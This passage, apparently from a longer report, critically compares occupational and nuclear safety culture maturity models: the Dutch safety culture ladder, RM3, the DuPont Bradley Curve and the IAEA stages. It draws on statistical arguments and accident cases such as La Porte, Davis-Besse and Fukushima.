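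An RM3 assessor collects interviews, documents and observations, considers how consistent, plentiful, sound and recent they are, and takes the most common level for each criterion. If seven of twelve pieces of evidence on incident investigation point to managed, three to standardised and two to predictable, the company is at the managed level for that criterion. ORR warns that organizations should never combine the 26 results into an overall level. A weak criterion therefore remains visible in RM3 as a separate result, whereas one weak theme can lower the whole grade under the Dutch rule.

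ORR also says that its inspectors collect evidence for RM3 in their ordinary work, not in separate RM3 inspections, and use the model to organize their thinking and their discussions with the company. ORR lists planning future regulatory activity among the uses of an assessment, so a railway company has some reason to look better than it is. But the company gets no certificate to show customers, and inspectors can investigate its accidents whatever its level. Companies also use RM3 to assess themselves. According to Crossrail, the organization set up to run the Elizabeth line's infrastructure in London chose it in 2015.

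This flexibility has made RM3 levels harder to compare between editions. The 2019 edition moved some pieces of evidence up a level and others down, so a company's level could change even if the company had not. ORR admits that this makes progress hard to track, but says RM3's real value lies in the conversations it prompts. That is a reasonable defence of a discussion tool, but it is hard to reconcile with ORR's other description of RM3 as a benchmark for comparing one year with the next.

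### Evaluation, cost and paperwork

The most direct outside criticism of the Dutch ladder is *Ladder tegen het licht* (2021), an article in the trade magazine *Arbo* by Robert Jan de Boer, who teaches safety management, and Dolf van der Beek, a workplace safety consultant at TNO. In their view, what auditors see on the day may not be typical, and the ladder's demands focus on individual behaviour at the expense of how the company is organized. Workers find ways around unworkable rules and become skilled at hiding these workarounds. De Boer and Van der Beek think using the ladder generally raises safety awareness, particularly on the lower levels, but they knew of no research that convincingly linked the levels to safety performance.

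That is the judgement of two experienced people, not the finding of a study, and they give no figures for the gain in awareness or for their doubts. Their worry about audits has some support elsewhere. Goncalves Filho and Waterson cite a study by Stian Antonsen, who compared a quantitative and a qualitative description of the safety culture on one Norwegian oil platform and found them dramatically different. The Dutch auditors sensibly use both self-assessment and interviews, but they do fewer interviews in the cheaper products.

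According to NEN's table of auditor days, a full level 3 audit takes 3 days for a firm of 10 workers and 31.5 days for a company of 10,000, so the small firm needs nearly a hundred times as much auditing per worker. This probably explains why the Dutch scheme has a special product for small companies. ORR also wrote a shorter set of criteria for heritage railways because, as it acknowledges in its *Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3)*, smaller organizations may find parts of the full model inaccessible.

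NEN does not require a company to document its safety arrangements, but a firm that wants an SCL Light statement must complete a questionnaire, compare the results with the level it wants, and write an action plan with deadlines and named people. The signatories of the Governance Code Veiligheid in de Bouw, who include the clients that impose the demand, say that attention to safety culture reduces paperwork and that the audit soon pays for itself because accidents cost more. They do not offer a calculation. Their 2022 guide had an appendix on costs, which the 2026 edition replaced with advice to ask a certification body.

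Unions are less visible than employers in these schemes. ORR credits eleven organizations with key roles in the 2019 edition of RM3, including Network Rail, Transport for London and a professional body for safety specialists. None is a trade union, although ORR describes unions in the model as an essential means of involving employees.

### Two bidders for one contract

Suppose two firms, Vos and Mulder, bid for a maintenance contract that requires level 3. Each has 100 workers and about 120 near misses a year. Vos's workers report 90 of them, and its managers have time to investigate 60. At Mulder, people who report trouble tend to get the worst shifts, so workers report only 4, and managers investigate all 4 thoroughly.

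On the theme of learning and improving, the auditors find that Vos has investigated 67 per cent of its reports and Mulder 100 per cent. Nobody has looked at 30 of Vos's reports, so the auditors may decide that it does not yet investigate incidents systematically. One orange rating for behaviour is enough to put Vos on level 2. Mulder gets level 3, although Vos has learned from fifteen times as many near misses.

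The rules do not intend this, and good auditors can prevent it. They should ask why 100 workers had only four near misses, and they can put that question to the workers themselves. Suppose a quarter of Mulder's operational staff would tell them the truth. In a full audit with 12 operational interviews, the auditors would have about a 3 per cent chance of interviewing none of these people (0.75 to the power of 12). In an SCL Light audit, which requires only 5, the chance rises to about 24 per cent. Clients accept either audit as proof of level 3. Even if the auditors did interview one frank worker, the result might not change, because they rate the most common patterns of behaviour and expect exceptions.

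The damage continues after the contract is awarded. Vos's safety manager has learned that each report she cannot follow up puts the next contract at risk. She could hire another investigator, but it would be cheaper to stop encouraging reports. She would not have to falsify anything, and the auditors would see an improvement.

NEN's accreditation rules and observers limit how lenient an auditor can be, but the company chooses and pays its certification body and may choose a different one for a later certification. A body known for failing its customers would presumably lose some of them.

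### The case for making the demand

Defenders of the Dutch scheme say that many contractors would not pay attention to safety culture unless clients demanded it. Van Vulpen, in *Veiligheid in aanbestedingen (ViA)*, argues that construction has many accidents despite sufficient rules and tools, that attitude and culture are decisive, and that clients therefore have to steer from the start. Snoeijer and Velsink add that a common minimum makes competition fairer, because a contractor that spends money on safety no longer has to bid against one that saves it. Main contractors must also pass the demand on, so it reaches firms that would never have applied by themselves. Clients have accepted some of the burden too. Amsterdam's engineering office, for instance, told bidders in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Governance Code Veiligheid in de Bouw en Veiligheid (GCvdB) in aanbestedingen (ViA)* that it planned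 to measure itself on the ladder before requiring level 2 of them.

This argument is strongest for a firm that has never discussed safety except after an accident. Such a firm now has to meet two outsiders who interview its workers, which is consistent with De Boer and Van der Beek's impression that awareness rises most on the lower levels. The argument is weaker for a firm like Mulder, which does pay attention to safety, but mainly to its files. The 90-day limit encourages this focus on files. De Boer and Van der Beek point out that changing a company's culture takes years, so a contractor that wins the work first and then has three months to reach level 3 can improve its records much faster than its habits.

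Clients could reduce the problem by accepting only full audits for dangerous work and by asking auditors to treat a very low number of reports as a warning. They would struggle to copy ORR, whose inspectors can use the levels just as a basis for discussion because they have legal powers to fall back on. A client has little power beyond the contract, and a main contractor with forty subcontractors will want one number from each of them.

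## The DuPont Bradley Curve and its claim about injury rates

The Bradley Curve is a safety culture model from DuPont, the American chemical company whose experience Shell drew on for its safety principles. It is a graph of injury rates across four levels of safety culture, with the rate falling as the level rises. Consultants use it to show a company where it stands and what it could gain by moving to a higher level.

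### Four levels and a falling line

The table summarises DuPont's descriptions of the levels, which are based on who takes responsibility for safety. The last column gives the nearest levels on the five-level ladder according to *Bradley Curve*, an HSE Blog article that calls the match approximate. HSE Blog is a website for practitioners, not the British regulator.

| Level | What people think | What DuPont expects of injuries | Nearest on the five-level ladder |
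|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Safety is a matter of luck, and nobody takes responsibility. | Accidents keep happening. | Pathological or reactive |
| Dependent | Safety means following rules that someone else makes. | The rate falls. | Calculative |
| Independent | Each person can make a difference and looks after himself or herself. | The rate falls further. | Proactive |
| Interdependent | Teams look after one another and do not accept risk-taking. | The rate approaches zero. | Generative |

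The five-level ladder and the DuPont Bradley Curve use "reactive" differently. A reactive company on the ladder does a lot after each accident, whereas people at DuPont's reactive level shrug accidents off. A practitioner in Professional Safety (2020) mixes the two meanings by describing a reactive company as one whose safety manager changes things only after an incident, a citation or a new regulation.

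DuPont's descriptions give no injury rate for any level, so a manager cannot use the curve to work out a site's level from its recordable injury rate, or the rate from the level. Some users instead assign levels by accident frequency. Bartel (2026), in *Using the Bradley Curve to improve occupational safety*, puts companies with frequent accidents at the first level and companies with few or none at the fourth. This makes the link between level and accidents circular, as it partly is at RSSB's top level.

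### A plant manager reads Covey

DuPont says it has used the curve with clients since 1995. Sources disagree about who Bradley was. Bartel calls him Berlin Bradley, a DuPont employee, while Think Insights' *The Bradley Curve* names him as Vernon Bradley, a safety professional. The most informative account, *Behind the Bradley Curve* by safety consultancy founder Terry Mathis (2016), says that a plant manager named Bradley read Stephen Covey's self-help book *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective People* and borrowed its labels. HSE Blog says that no primary publication settles his first name. It is reasonable to accept that he was a plant manager named Bradley, but his first name remains uncertain.

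Covey argued that people who form seven habits, such as being proactive and putting first things first, grow from dependence to independence and then to interdependence. In his view, people must learn to function independently before they can work well with others. Bradley applied these three stages to the safety culture of a workforce, and the curve adds a reactive stage before them.

Covey was describing one person, and Mathis points out that Bradley's version assumes the people in a group pass through the stages at about the same time. A plant of 300 people could easily have experienced fitters who correct each other's work and new starters who wait for instructions. Averaging the two groups might place the plant at the "independent" stage, even though neither group is there.

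### The evidence DuPont offers

DuPont began using its Safety Perception Survey, which covers people from managers to shop-floor workers, in 1999. The current version has 24 questions about leadership, structure, and processes and actions, according to dss+ (2025), the consultancy that grew out of DuPont's consulting arm, DuPont Sustainable Solutions. Analysts convert the answers into a proprietary score called Relative Culture Strength and plot the results on the curve beside those of other companies in the same industry.

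In 2009 DuPont compared the strength of organizations' safety cultures with their injury rates. The study drew on 427,000 responses from more than 1,800 plant sites in 64 industries and 41 countries. DuPont says the study demonstrated a "direct correlation", as the curve predicted. *The ROI of Safety* (2013), a DuPont article in the trade magazine *Occupational Health & Safety*, calls the correlation strong and says the injury data came from the organizations surveyed. Neither account gives a correlation coefficient, the number of organizations that supplied injury data, or the years the data cover.

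The database has grown since then. A webinar announcement in Occupational Health & Safety (2011) mentions more than 620,000 responses and 3,300 sites, and dss+ now has more than 5.5 million responses from over 10,000 locations. The larger sample does not show how the analysts used the responses. A firm that sells the survey and the consulting that follows it holds the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without its help. HSE Blog reports that the curve lacks peer-reviewed validation and traces the injury claims to promotional material. It is also a secondary source, but neither DuPont nor dss+ mentions an outside check in its public accounts of the survey.

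Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, chose questions for a survey of one division partly to connect with DuPont's 2014 survey, according to its *Division 1000 Safety Culture* slides. This suggests that people outside DuPont found the questions sensible, but it doesn't show whether the answers are linked to fewer injuries.

DuPont claims that quality, productivity and profits also improve, but the evidence for this is even weaker. An infographic by dss+ refers to direct cost savings at eight US companies that had undertaken major safety projects, but eight satisfied clients are not a representative sample.

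### What a correlation would establish

The 2009 study's 427,000 responses make it look larger than it was, because injury rates are measured for sites or companies, not individuals. The responses provide at most about 1,800 data points, each representing an average of nearly 240 people. That is still plenty to rule out coincidence, but there are doubts about what else could produce a correlation in such data.

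DuPont says the study included "best" and "worst" performing organizations. This may only mean that it covered the full range, but if the analysts deliberately picked extremes, the correlation would be stronger than it is among ordinary companies. Suppose culture scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3 (ignoring the minus sign) across all companies. An analysis of only the companies with the best and worst tenth of culture scores would find a correlation of about 0.49. The share of the variation in injury rates associated with culture would appear to rise from 9 per cent to 24 per cent.

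Pooling industries can have a similar effect. A research laboratory has fewer injuries than a foundry because the work is less dangerous, and its staff may also rate management more favorably because they are better paid and less tired. Differences like these among the 64 industries could produce a falling line on the graph even if culture made no difference within any of them. dss+ now compares clients with others in their industry, a sensible precaution. DuPont's summary of the 2009 study does not say whether the analysts did the same.

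Injuries may also influence survey answers. A crew that has gone two years without an accident will probably rate its managers' commitment to safety higher than a crew that saw a colleague lose a hand last month. Researchers test for this, as in *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010), which examined both the leading and the lagging effects of process safety climate in a large sample of chemical workers. A correlation is not enough to support DuPont's promise that an organization can "predictably reduce" injuries by strengthening its culture. To support that promise, DuPont would need to follow sites whose culture improved and compare them with similar sites whose culture did not.

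The 2013 article says the correlation supports the premise that a strong safety culture is a *prerequisite* for sustained high performance. If that were so, no company with a weak culture would have a long record of few injuries, but a strong correlation is compatible with dozens of such companies. It would help if DuPont published any exceptions in its own database and how many years they lasted.

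### How a site can halve its injury rate by luck

Chance cannot explain a correlation across 1,800 sites. If anything, random variation in injury counts makes a real relationship look weaker. Chance matters far more when a single client moves up the curve and then checks its injury log to see whether the effort worked.

A site with about 200 full-time workers logs 400,000 working hours a year. If its true recordable injury rate is 2.0 per 200,000 hours, it should expect 4 injuries a year. If nothing at the site changes and injuries happen independently of one another, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k injuries is e^−4 × 4^k / k!. This gives 1.8 per cent for no injuries, 7.3 per cent for one and 14.7 per cent for two, so the site has about a 24 per cent chance of recording two or fewer injuries in any given year.

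| Recordable injuries in the year | Rate the site reports | Share of years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.0 | 24% |
| 3 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 55% |
| 6 to 8 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 19% |
| 9 or more | 4.5 or more | 2% |

The site records between 1 and 8 injuries in 96 per cent of years. In about one year in four, its rate is 1.0 or less, and it appears to have halved its injuries. It is about as likely to record 6 or more injuries in a year, and safety then appears to have collapsed.

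The timing of a safety programme makes this worse, because managers tend to call in consultants after a bad year. Suppose the site hires them only after a year with 6 or more injuries. Such years average 6.9 injuries, but the expected number for the following year is still 4 because the site's true rate hasn't changed. Average injuries therefore fall by 42 per cent in the consultants' first year even if they do nothing, an effect called regression to the mean.

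Suppose a programme halves the site's true rate, from 4 injuries a year to 2. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change with a conventional statistical test at the 5 per cent level, the site would need roughly 12 years of records from before the programme and 12 from after it. dss+ suggests repeating the survey every two to three years, by which time a site this size will have recorded perhaps a dozen injuries. Real counts also vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, because one accident can injure several people.

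Twelve such sites that start the same programme together could pool their data and get an answer from one year before and one year after. They would also need a comparison group of twelve similar sites that did not start it. If managers adopted the programme because of a bad year, injury rates would probably fall afterwards even if the programme had no effect.

### Injuries that never reach the log

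These calculations assume that the site records every injury, but an injury rate depends on what people report and how they classify it. US rules count an injury as recordable if, among other things, it requires medical treatment beyond first aid. Stitching a cut is medical treatment, but closing it with adhesive strips is first aid. A company that wants a lower rate can therefore press the clinic to favor first aid without falsifying records. It can also give its most dangerous jobs to a contractor that supervises its own workers, whose injuries then go in the contractor's log.

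Recorded injuries also depend on workers reporting them. A welder with a burnt wrist may say nothing if his crew is about to get a bonus for a year without injuries. If the 200-worker site records 90 per cent of its injuries one year and 45 per cent the next, its expected count drops from 3.6 to 1.8, even if the true injury rate stays the same. The safety manager would see the same halving as before, but this one could last for years.

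Under-reporting could distort the curve in either direction. At a reactive site, workers who fear for their jobs may hide injuries. If an honest new manager gains their trust, the recorded rate will rise and the site will appear to be moving backwards. At the interdependent end, DuPont's article recommends making zero injuries the only acceptable goal and celebrating zero to keep people motivated. People in a close-knit team are reluctant to end an injury-free run, so the celebrations give them a reason to under-report the injuries that the curve's designers use to measure success. Resilience engineers also have wider objections to zero-accident targets.

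Deaths are much harder to hide than injuries, but there are too few of them to be a useful measure at a single site. HSE Blog quotes official US statistics of 3.3 workplace deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024. At that rate, a site with 200 full-time workers would average one death in about 150 years.

### Texas City, Belle and La Porte

If a release of toxic gas killed four people at the 200-worker site and nobody else got hurt that year, the recordable rate would be 2.0, the same as if four people had each broken a finger. The rate counts every recordable injury equally, and most of them are falls, cuts and strains. Explosions and large releases are so rare that most sites have none for decades, so a site's rate depends almost entirely on its personal safety and contains hardly any information about process safety.

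In March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five US refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had mistakenly taken its improving personal injury rates, which do not measure the risk of such explosions, as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

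DuPont's own plants are a harder test for the curve, because DuPont was selling it to others at the time. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) examined three accidents that happened within 33 hours at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in January 2010. In one of them, a hose carrying phosgene, a highly toxic gas, burst in front of a worker, who died the next evening. Inspectioneering's *CSB Votes to Approve Final Report* (2011) states that the hose had been in service for seven months, although the plant was supposed to replace it at least once a month. According to the Center for Public Integrity, documents attached to the investigation show that DuPont had rejected a safer way of handling phosgene as too expensive.

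According to the CSB, its chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, said that DuPont had worked for years to drive its injury rate down to zero, so the accidents surprised and alarmed the board. Even professional investigators had evidently expected a company with a low injury rate to maintain its phosgene hoses well. His colleague John Bresland referred to DuPont's "historically strong work and safety culture" and hoped that the company was examining that culture at all its sites.

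Later in 2010, welding sparks ignited vapour in a tank at DuPont's plant in Buffalo, New York, and killed one worker. ISHN's *CSB chief on DuPont LaPorte investigation* reports that DuPont had not effectively isolated the tank from a hazardous process or adequately monitored the area for gas. On 15 November 2014, more than 23,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable liquid, escaped at the plant in La Porte, Texas, and killed four workers. Detectors picked up releases that evening, but nobody reported them, according to CHEManager's *DuPont Receives Scathing Safety Report from CSB*. CHEManager also cites press reports of eight deaths at DuPont sites within seven years. Six of them occurred at Belle, Buffalo and La Porte, all in process accidents.

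The CSB (2019) blamed a long chain of failures for the deaths at La Porte. According to EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB Cites Chain of Failures in DuPont Plant Deaths*, the board found that the root cause was a flawed engineering design and a lack of safeguards. The board also found that weaknesses in audits, corrective actions and the formal assessment of process safety culture made the accident worse. DuPont sold culture surveys to companies around the world, but the board found fault with how it assessed the process safety culture of its own plant. The title page of the CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) lists this assessment as one of three key issues.

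These accidents undermine DuPont's broader promise that the curve applies to process safety as well as injuries. *A Key Factor In Hazardous Processes* (Soczek, 2011), a conference paper from DuPont's consulting arm, applied the four levels to process safety and said that years of data had calibrated the model against performance. The abstract does not say what "performance" meant. If it meant injury rates, the calibration did not cover equipment such as hoses and vent lines. The accidents don't refute the curve as DuPont states it, since DuPont promises a lower injury rate and apparently had one. Proving that the survey graded the plants wrongly would require the culture scores of Belle and La Porte from before the accidents.

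Companies can measure process safety separately from injuries, as DuPont now does. In *Protect people and the planet*, DuPont reports that 84 per cent of its manufacturing sites had no injuries, and separately praises a site in Dongguan, China, for going more than 22 years without a Tier 1 or Tier 2 incident, the industry's terms for more serious process releases and fires. This is an improvement, but such incidents are rare enough that a badly maintained plant can also go years without one. The share of hoses replaced on time would have been more useful at Belle, because managers could have seen the problem in that figure for six months before anyone died.

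### Critics, and the curve as a teaching aid

Mathis objects that the curve describes levels without explaining how to move between them. Covey thought people progressed by forming particular habits, but users of the Bradley Curve kept his progression without the habits. In *The Bradley Curve* (2017), Mathis calls the stages three more lagging indicators, since a company learns that it has become interdependent only after whatever caused the change has happened. He proposes identifying the habits that make safety work effective, then measuring whether workers have the knowledge, skill and desire to practise them. This would at least give managers something to act on, though it assumes that someone knows which habits those are.

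Other critics object to how the curve portrays people. Some versions say that workers at the first level rely on "natural instincts", and the critics reply that people's natural instinct is to stay alive. This seems a little unfair, since DuPont's own text says that people at this level rely on luck, not that they want to get hurt. The critics have a better point about the top level, where workers correct one another. This can be kind, but under a zero target it can become mutual surveillance, with colleagues pressing each other to conform and perhaps to keep quiet.

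HSE Blog's complaint, that the curve directs attention to workers' behaviour and away from the design of the plant, is the most serious of these. Bartel states the underlying theory, that human behaviour causes most workplace accidents or at least fails to prevent them. This is true of every accident if behaviour includes designing plants and setting maintenance budgets, but the curve's levels refer to workers who follow rules, look after themselves and look after each other. Workers looking after each other would not have corrected the design at La Porte or replaced the old hose at Belle.

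The strongest defence of the curve is its usefulness in training, which doesn't depend on its injury axis. Its four levels and single picture are easy to remember, and they draw attention to a distinction that audits tend to miss, between a worker who wears goggles because the supervisor is watching and one who wears them unsupervised on the night shift. Trainers can build a discussion around that distinction in an hour. EHS Today's *NSC 2012* (2012) describes how Rosanne Danner of DuPont Sustainable Solutions gave her audience polling devices at a 2012 safety congress and had them answer questions about culture during her talk.

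Bartel suggests a more revealing exercise. Employees rate both the workforce and its managers on a scale from 1 to 12 that spans the four levels, and the ratings are plotted with the workforce on one axis and management on the other. Managers should worry most about ratings that put the workforce ahead of them, because these mean that staff think their bosses are holding safety back. The dss+ survey produces something similar when it breaks down the answers by job role. Using a ladder this way, to start a discussion, does not depend on any connection with accidents.

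The curve does some harm when people treat it as a timetable rather than a teaching aid. Bartel warns companies not to skip levels and says the whole climb can take 8 to 10 years. He also thinks a system of safety officers is worthwhile only from the third level onwards, but offers no evidence for this. A second-level company that believed him would delay appointing officers who might soon spot a hazard such as a leaking flange.

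A trainer could run the same exercise without the injury rate on the slide. She would then not have to explain why a site had six injuries the year after it moved up a level.

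## The IAEA's three stages of nuclear safety culture

A nuclear operator can learn almost nothing about reactor safety from injury rates, and most plants will never have a reactor accident to count. Operators therefore have to judge their safety culture by how people work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, gave them a three-stage model for this purpose. *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (IAEA, 1998), a guide for organizations that build, run or dismantle nuclear installations, describes the model most fully.

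### Rules, goals and improvement

An organization at stage I sees safety as a requirement imposed by governments and regulators. It treats safety as a technical matter and thinks following the rules is enough. At stage II, managers want good safety performance even without pressure from a regulator, and pursue it like any other business aim, through targets, procedures and training. At stage III, people throughout the organization keep looking for ways to improve safety and understand how behaviour and attitudes affect it.

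The table summarizes how the IAEA expects an organization at each stage to behave.

| | Stage I: rules | Stage II: goals | Stage III: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Managers blame people for breaking the rules. | Managers add procedures and retraining, and blame people a little less. | People find out what happened and change the work process. |
| Conflicts | Departments compete and leave conflicts unresolved. | Managers discourage conflict in the name of teamwork. | People admit the conflict and look for a solution that suits both sides. |
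| Time horizon | The organization reacts to each problem as it comes and puts short-term profit first. | It concentrates on day-to-day matters and rewards people who beat their goals, whatever the later consequences. | It anticipates problems, and studies short-term results to improve long-term ones. |
| Regulators, suppliers and contractors | It treats them cautiously or as opponents. | It keeps its distance, and they have to earn its trust. | It works with them. |

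Suppose a contractor's fitter leaves a valve closed after working on a backup cooling pump, because two neighbouring valves have similar labels and the job is running late. At stage I, the plant bans the fitter from the site. At stage II, it adds a signature to the checklist and retrains the contractor's crew, but still pays the maintenance manager a bonus for finishing on time. At stage III, it changes the labels, works out with the contractor how much time the job needs, and warns other plants that have the same valves.

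In Stage II, safety improves for a while and then reaches a plateau, which gives the organization a reason to go further. Managers don't understand why extra controls no longer help. The IAEA attributes the plateau to their neglect of behaviour and attitudes. It borrows a learning cycle from the educational theorist David Kolb, in which people review their experience, form ideas and try them out. The organization goes through this cycle at each stage, considering only technical solutions at first, then also procedures and retraining, and finally culture as well.

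The IAEA's training guide *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) gives rough dates for the stages. The emphasis on rules was typical of the 1980s and before, the emphasis on goals of the late 1980s and the 1990s, and the third stage of the late 1990s and beyond. The sequence is thus partly a history of what safety specialists believed, which makes it weaker as a claim about any one plant. A company that opened its first reactor in 2005 could have hired managers who already held the third view.

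### Choosing a stage by majority

The training guide offers a simple way to grade an organization. An individual or a group chooses the stage that best fits the organization on each of five factors: its view of mistakes, its time focus, the role of its managers, how it handles conflict, and its view of people. The organization's grade is the stage chosen most often.

A group could choose stage 3 for mistakes, conflict and people, and stage 1 for time focus and managers. The plant would then be at stage 3, even though its managers press staff for results and think only of the short term. Under the Dutch rule, where the weakest theme sets the limit, the same plant would be at stage 1. Britain's rail regulator would refuse to combine the scores. If stages 1 and 3 tie, the IAEA advises drawing an arrow between them. This shows the tie accurately, but it is hard to say what the arrow means if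 a plant must pass through stage 2 to get from one to the other.

The five factors don't cover the condition of the equipment. They also omit relations with regulators, which the longer stage descriptions include. The IAEA seems to have intended the exercise more for discussion than for measurement. It expects people from different levels of an organization to choose differently, and suggests repeating the exercise with only senior managers or only engineers and asking why the results differ.

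### The IAEA's own reservations

The IAEA wrote in 1998 that an organization may show any combination of the characteristics of its three stages at any time. *Key practical issues in strengthening safety culture* (2002), by the IAEA's expert advisers on nuclear safety, called the stages a "simple and idealized representation" of a complex process and added that some parts of an organization may be ahead of others. For example, a maintenance department could be at stage I while the control room is at stage III.

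In its 1998 guide, the IAEA wrote that "No composite measure of safety culture exists" and that one was unlikely to be found. It recommended tracking separate indicators of behaviour, attitudes and beliefs. But it also suggested that a survey based on the stage descriptions could establish which stage an organization has reached. The majority method of 2002 produces the kind of single result that the IAEA had warned about.

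The advisers nevertheless insisted that organizations should go through the earlier stages before attempting the third. They reasoned that good safety performance requires high-quality engineering and a habit of following rules, both of which an organization has to maintain as it moves on. But needing these doesn't mean a plant must acquire them first. A new plant could work on engineering, rules and staff involvement together. According to the training guide, nobody should look down on rules either, because strict compliance may be essential in an emergency.

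To help organizations identify their stage, the advisers asked three questions. Does the organization achieve safety mainly through high engineering standards? Does it have clear safety goals and a comprehensive management system? Are most people, at all levels, routinely involved in improving safety? They thought most nuclear organizations could generally answer yes to the first two questions, but fewer could answer yes to the third.

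### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. There, only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the coolant, which is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure when the reactor runs. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) lists Davis-Besse among the events that weaknesses in safety culture contributed to.

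The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, and had therefore carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection of the nozzles largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

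Warning signs had appeared for years. Around 1999, rust began to clog the filters of the radiation monitors near the reactor, and staff had to change them every few days instead of about once a month. Workers also saw boric acid deposits on the lid during refuelling in 1998 and 2000 and left some there, although the plant's procedure required them to clean and inspect the metal. FirstEnergy's investigators concluded that managers had focused on production and done the minimum regulators required, so people came to accept degraded conditions.

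This conclusion is close to the IAEA's description of stage I. But an assessor who visited in 2001 would probably have chosen stage II, because the plant had safety goals, written procedures and a system for tracking corrective actions, and could have answered yes to the advisers' first two questions. Even stage I may be too generous, because it describes an organization that does only what the rules require, and Davis-Besse broke one of its own rules about the reactor lid. The IAEA's model has no level for rule-breaking, just as Fleming's offshore model has none for concealment.

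The 1998 guide's list of symptoms of a weakening safety culture would have been more useful than its stages. An inspector can count many of these symptoms, such as overdue corrective actions and documents past their review dates. The guide also warns that when a problem keeps returning, the organization has usually misidentified the cause. Someone who asked why the filters kept clogging might have traced the problem to the lid without rating the organization's safety culture.

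### Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest utility, had a more mixed reputation. In 2002 it emerged that TEPCO had falsified inspection records for years. Its president resigned, and the company shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks and promised to reform. By February 2011, the regulator trusted TEPCO enough to approve ten more years of operation for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, which was almost 40 years old.

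On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out nearly all its power, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO had designed the plant's defences for waves of about 6 metres. Its engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami might exceed 15 metres, but managers asked an outside engineering society to study the question further. TEPCO gave the regulator that figure four days before the disaster.

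In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in the English edition of its report that the fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, including reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. The IAEA had described a similar danger in 1998. It said that people may follow instructions strictly where a national culture accepts large differences in status. This helps safety until something unforeseen happens and somebody needs to object and stop work.

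National culture can't be the whole explanation, though. The Onagawa plant, run by another Japanese company, was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a tsunami of similar height, but it shut down safely, largely because the company had built it on much higher ground.

TEPCO is difficult to place on the IAEA's stages. Its delay in deciding what to do about the tsunami risk fits the short time horizon of the first two stages. Its relations with regulators might have met the stage III call for collaboration. An assessor could have taken the friendly terms between the two sides for maturity, but the parliamentary commission took them for collusion. The falsified records, like those at Davis-Besse, belong below stage I.

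The IAEA's three stages deal mostly with what a visitor can see in an organization and what its members say they value, and less with what they take for granted. The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein distinguished these three levels and called the last one basic assumptions. The IAEA's 2002 training guide gave an example of a basic assumption, the belief that a properly designed nuclear plant is inherently safe. In 2015, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that a major factor in the Fukushima Daiichi accident was nearly the same belief, widespread in Japan, that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that such an accident was unthinkable. None of the stages includes this assumption, so a company could listen to its staff and treat mistakes as lessons while still believing that its sea wall was high enough.

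Both operators are easy to grade now because investigators who know that a plant has failed look for signs of a bad culture. Nobody has searched the files of plants that have not failed as thoroughly. The two cases are good evidence that the stage descriptions leave out important things, but they cannot show whether plants at lower stages have more accidents.

### From stages to traits

The nuclear industry had already begun to describe a good safety culture as a set of traits that a healthy organization has, with no lower levels. In 2004, after Davis-Besse, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American operators' own standards body, published principles for a strong nuclear safety culture. In 2006, the IAEA adopted five characteristics of safety culture, including clear leadership and clear accountability for safety.

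The IAEA then changed its formal requirements. According to IAEA (2016), a strong safety culture requires leadership, a management system and a systemic approach that considers how people, technology and organization affect one another. Juan Carlos Lentijo, the agency's deputy director general, said that putting safety first was a job for chief executives as well as control room staff (World Nuclear News, *IAEA highlights senior management's role in maintaining safety*). The new requirements also oblige senior managers to commission regular assessments of their organization's safety culture.

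The IAEA's 2016 self-assessment guide gives the fullest reasons for working differently. The IAEA describes improvement as a "non-linear process" and culture as essentially impossible to measure, so an assessment cannot produce a performance index. It notes that departments have their own subcultures, and argues that the usual search for faults makes people defensive and that an assessor who starts with a picture of the ideal culture may misread the real one.

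A trained team from inside the organization, with outside help the first time, therefore works in this order:

1. It studies documents, sends out questionnaires, watches people at work, and holds interviews and group discussions.
2. It looks for themes in the material from each method separately and draws conclusions from each.
3. It puts these together into a description of the culture as it is.
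4. Only then does it compare that description with the IAEA's five characteristics, and it discusses the findings with staff before choosing what to change.

Such a team could in principle have uncovered the belief that a large tsunami was unthinkable, while a group choosing among five boxes would not have. But the team's members share the assumptions of the place they are studying, and at TEPCO they would probably have shared that belief. The method also takes far more time than the majority vote.

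The traits themselves changed for a more practical reason. Caroline Pike, an adviser at the IAEA, explained in an agency article that operators had to follow guidelines from several bodies that were similar in intent but different in structure, which made their culture harder to assess. The agency worked with regulators, INPO and the World Association of Nuclear Operators on a common version. It held workshops in 2016 to make this version easier to translate and to use outside power plants, and in 2017 on the needs of medicine. The result, *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020), is a working document with ten traits and 43 attributes. The traits include a questioning attitude, continuous learning and the freedom to raise concerns. The IAEA has also put a framework of traits in the appendix of a safety guide that was still a draft in September 2025.

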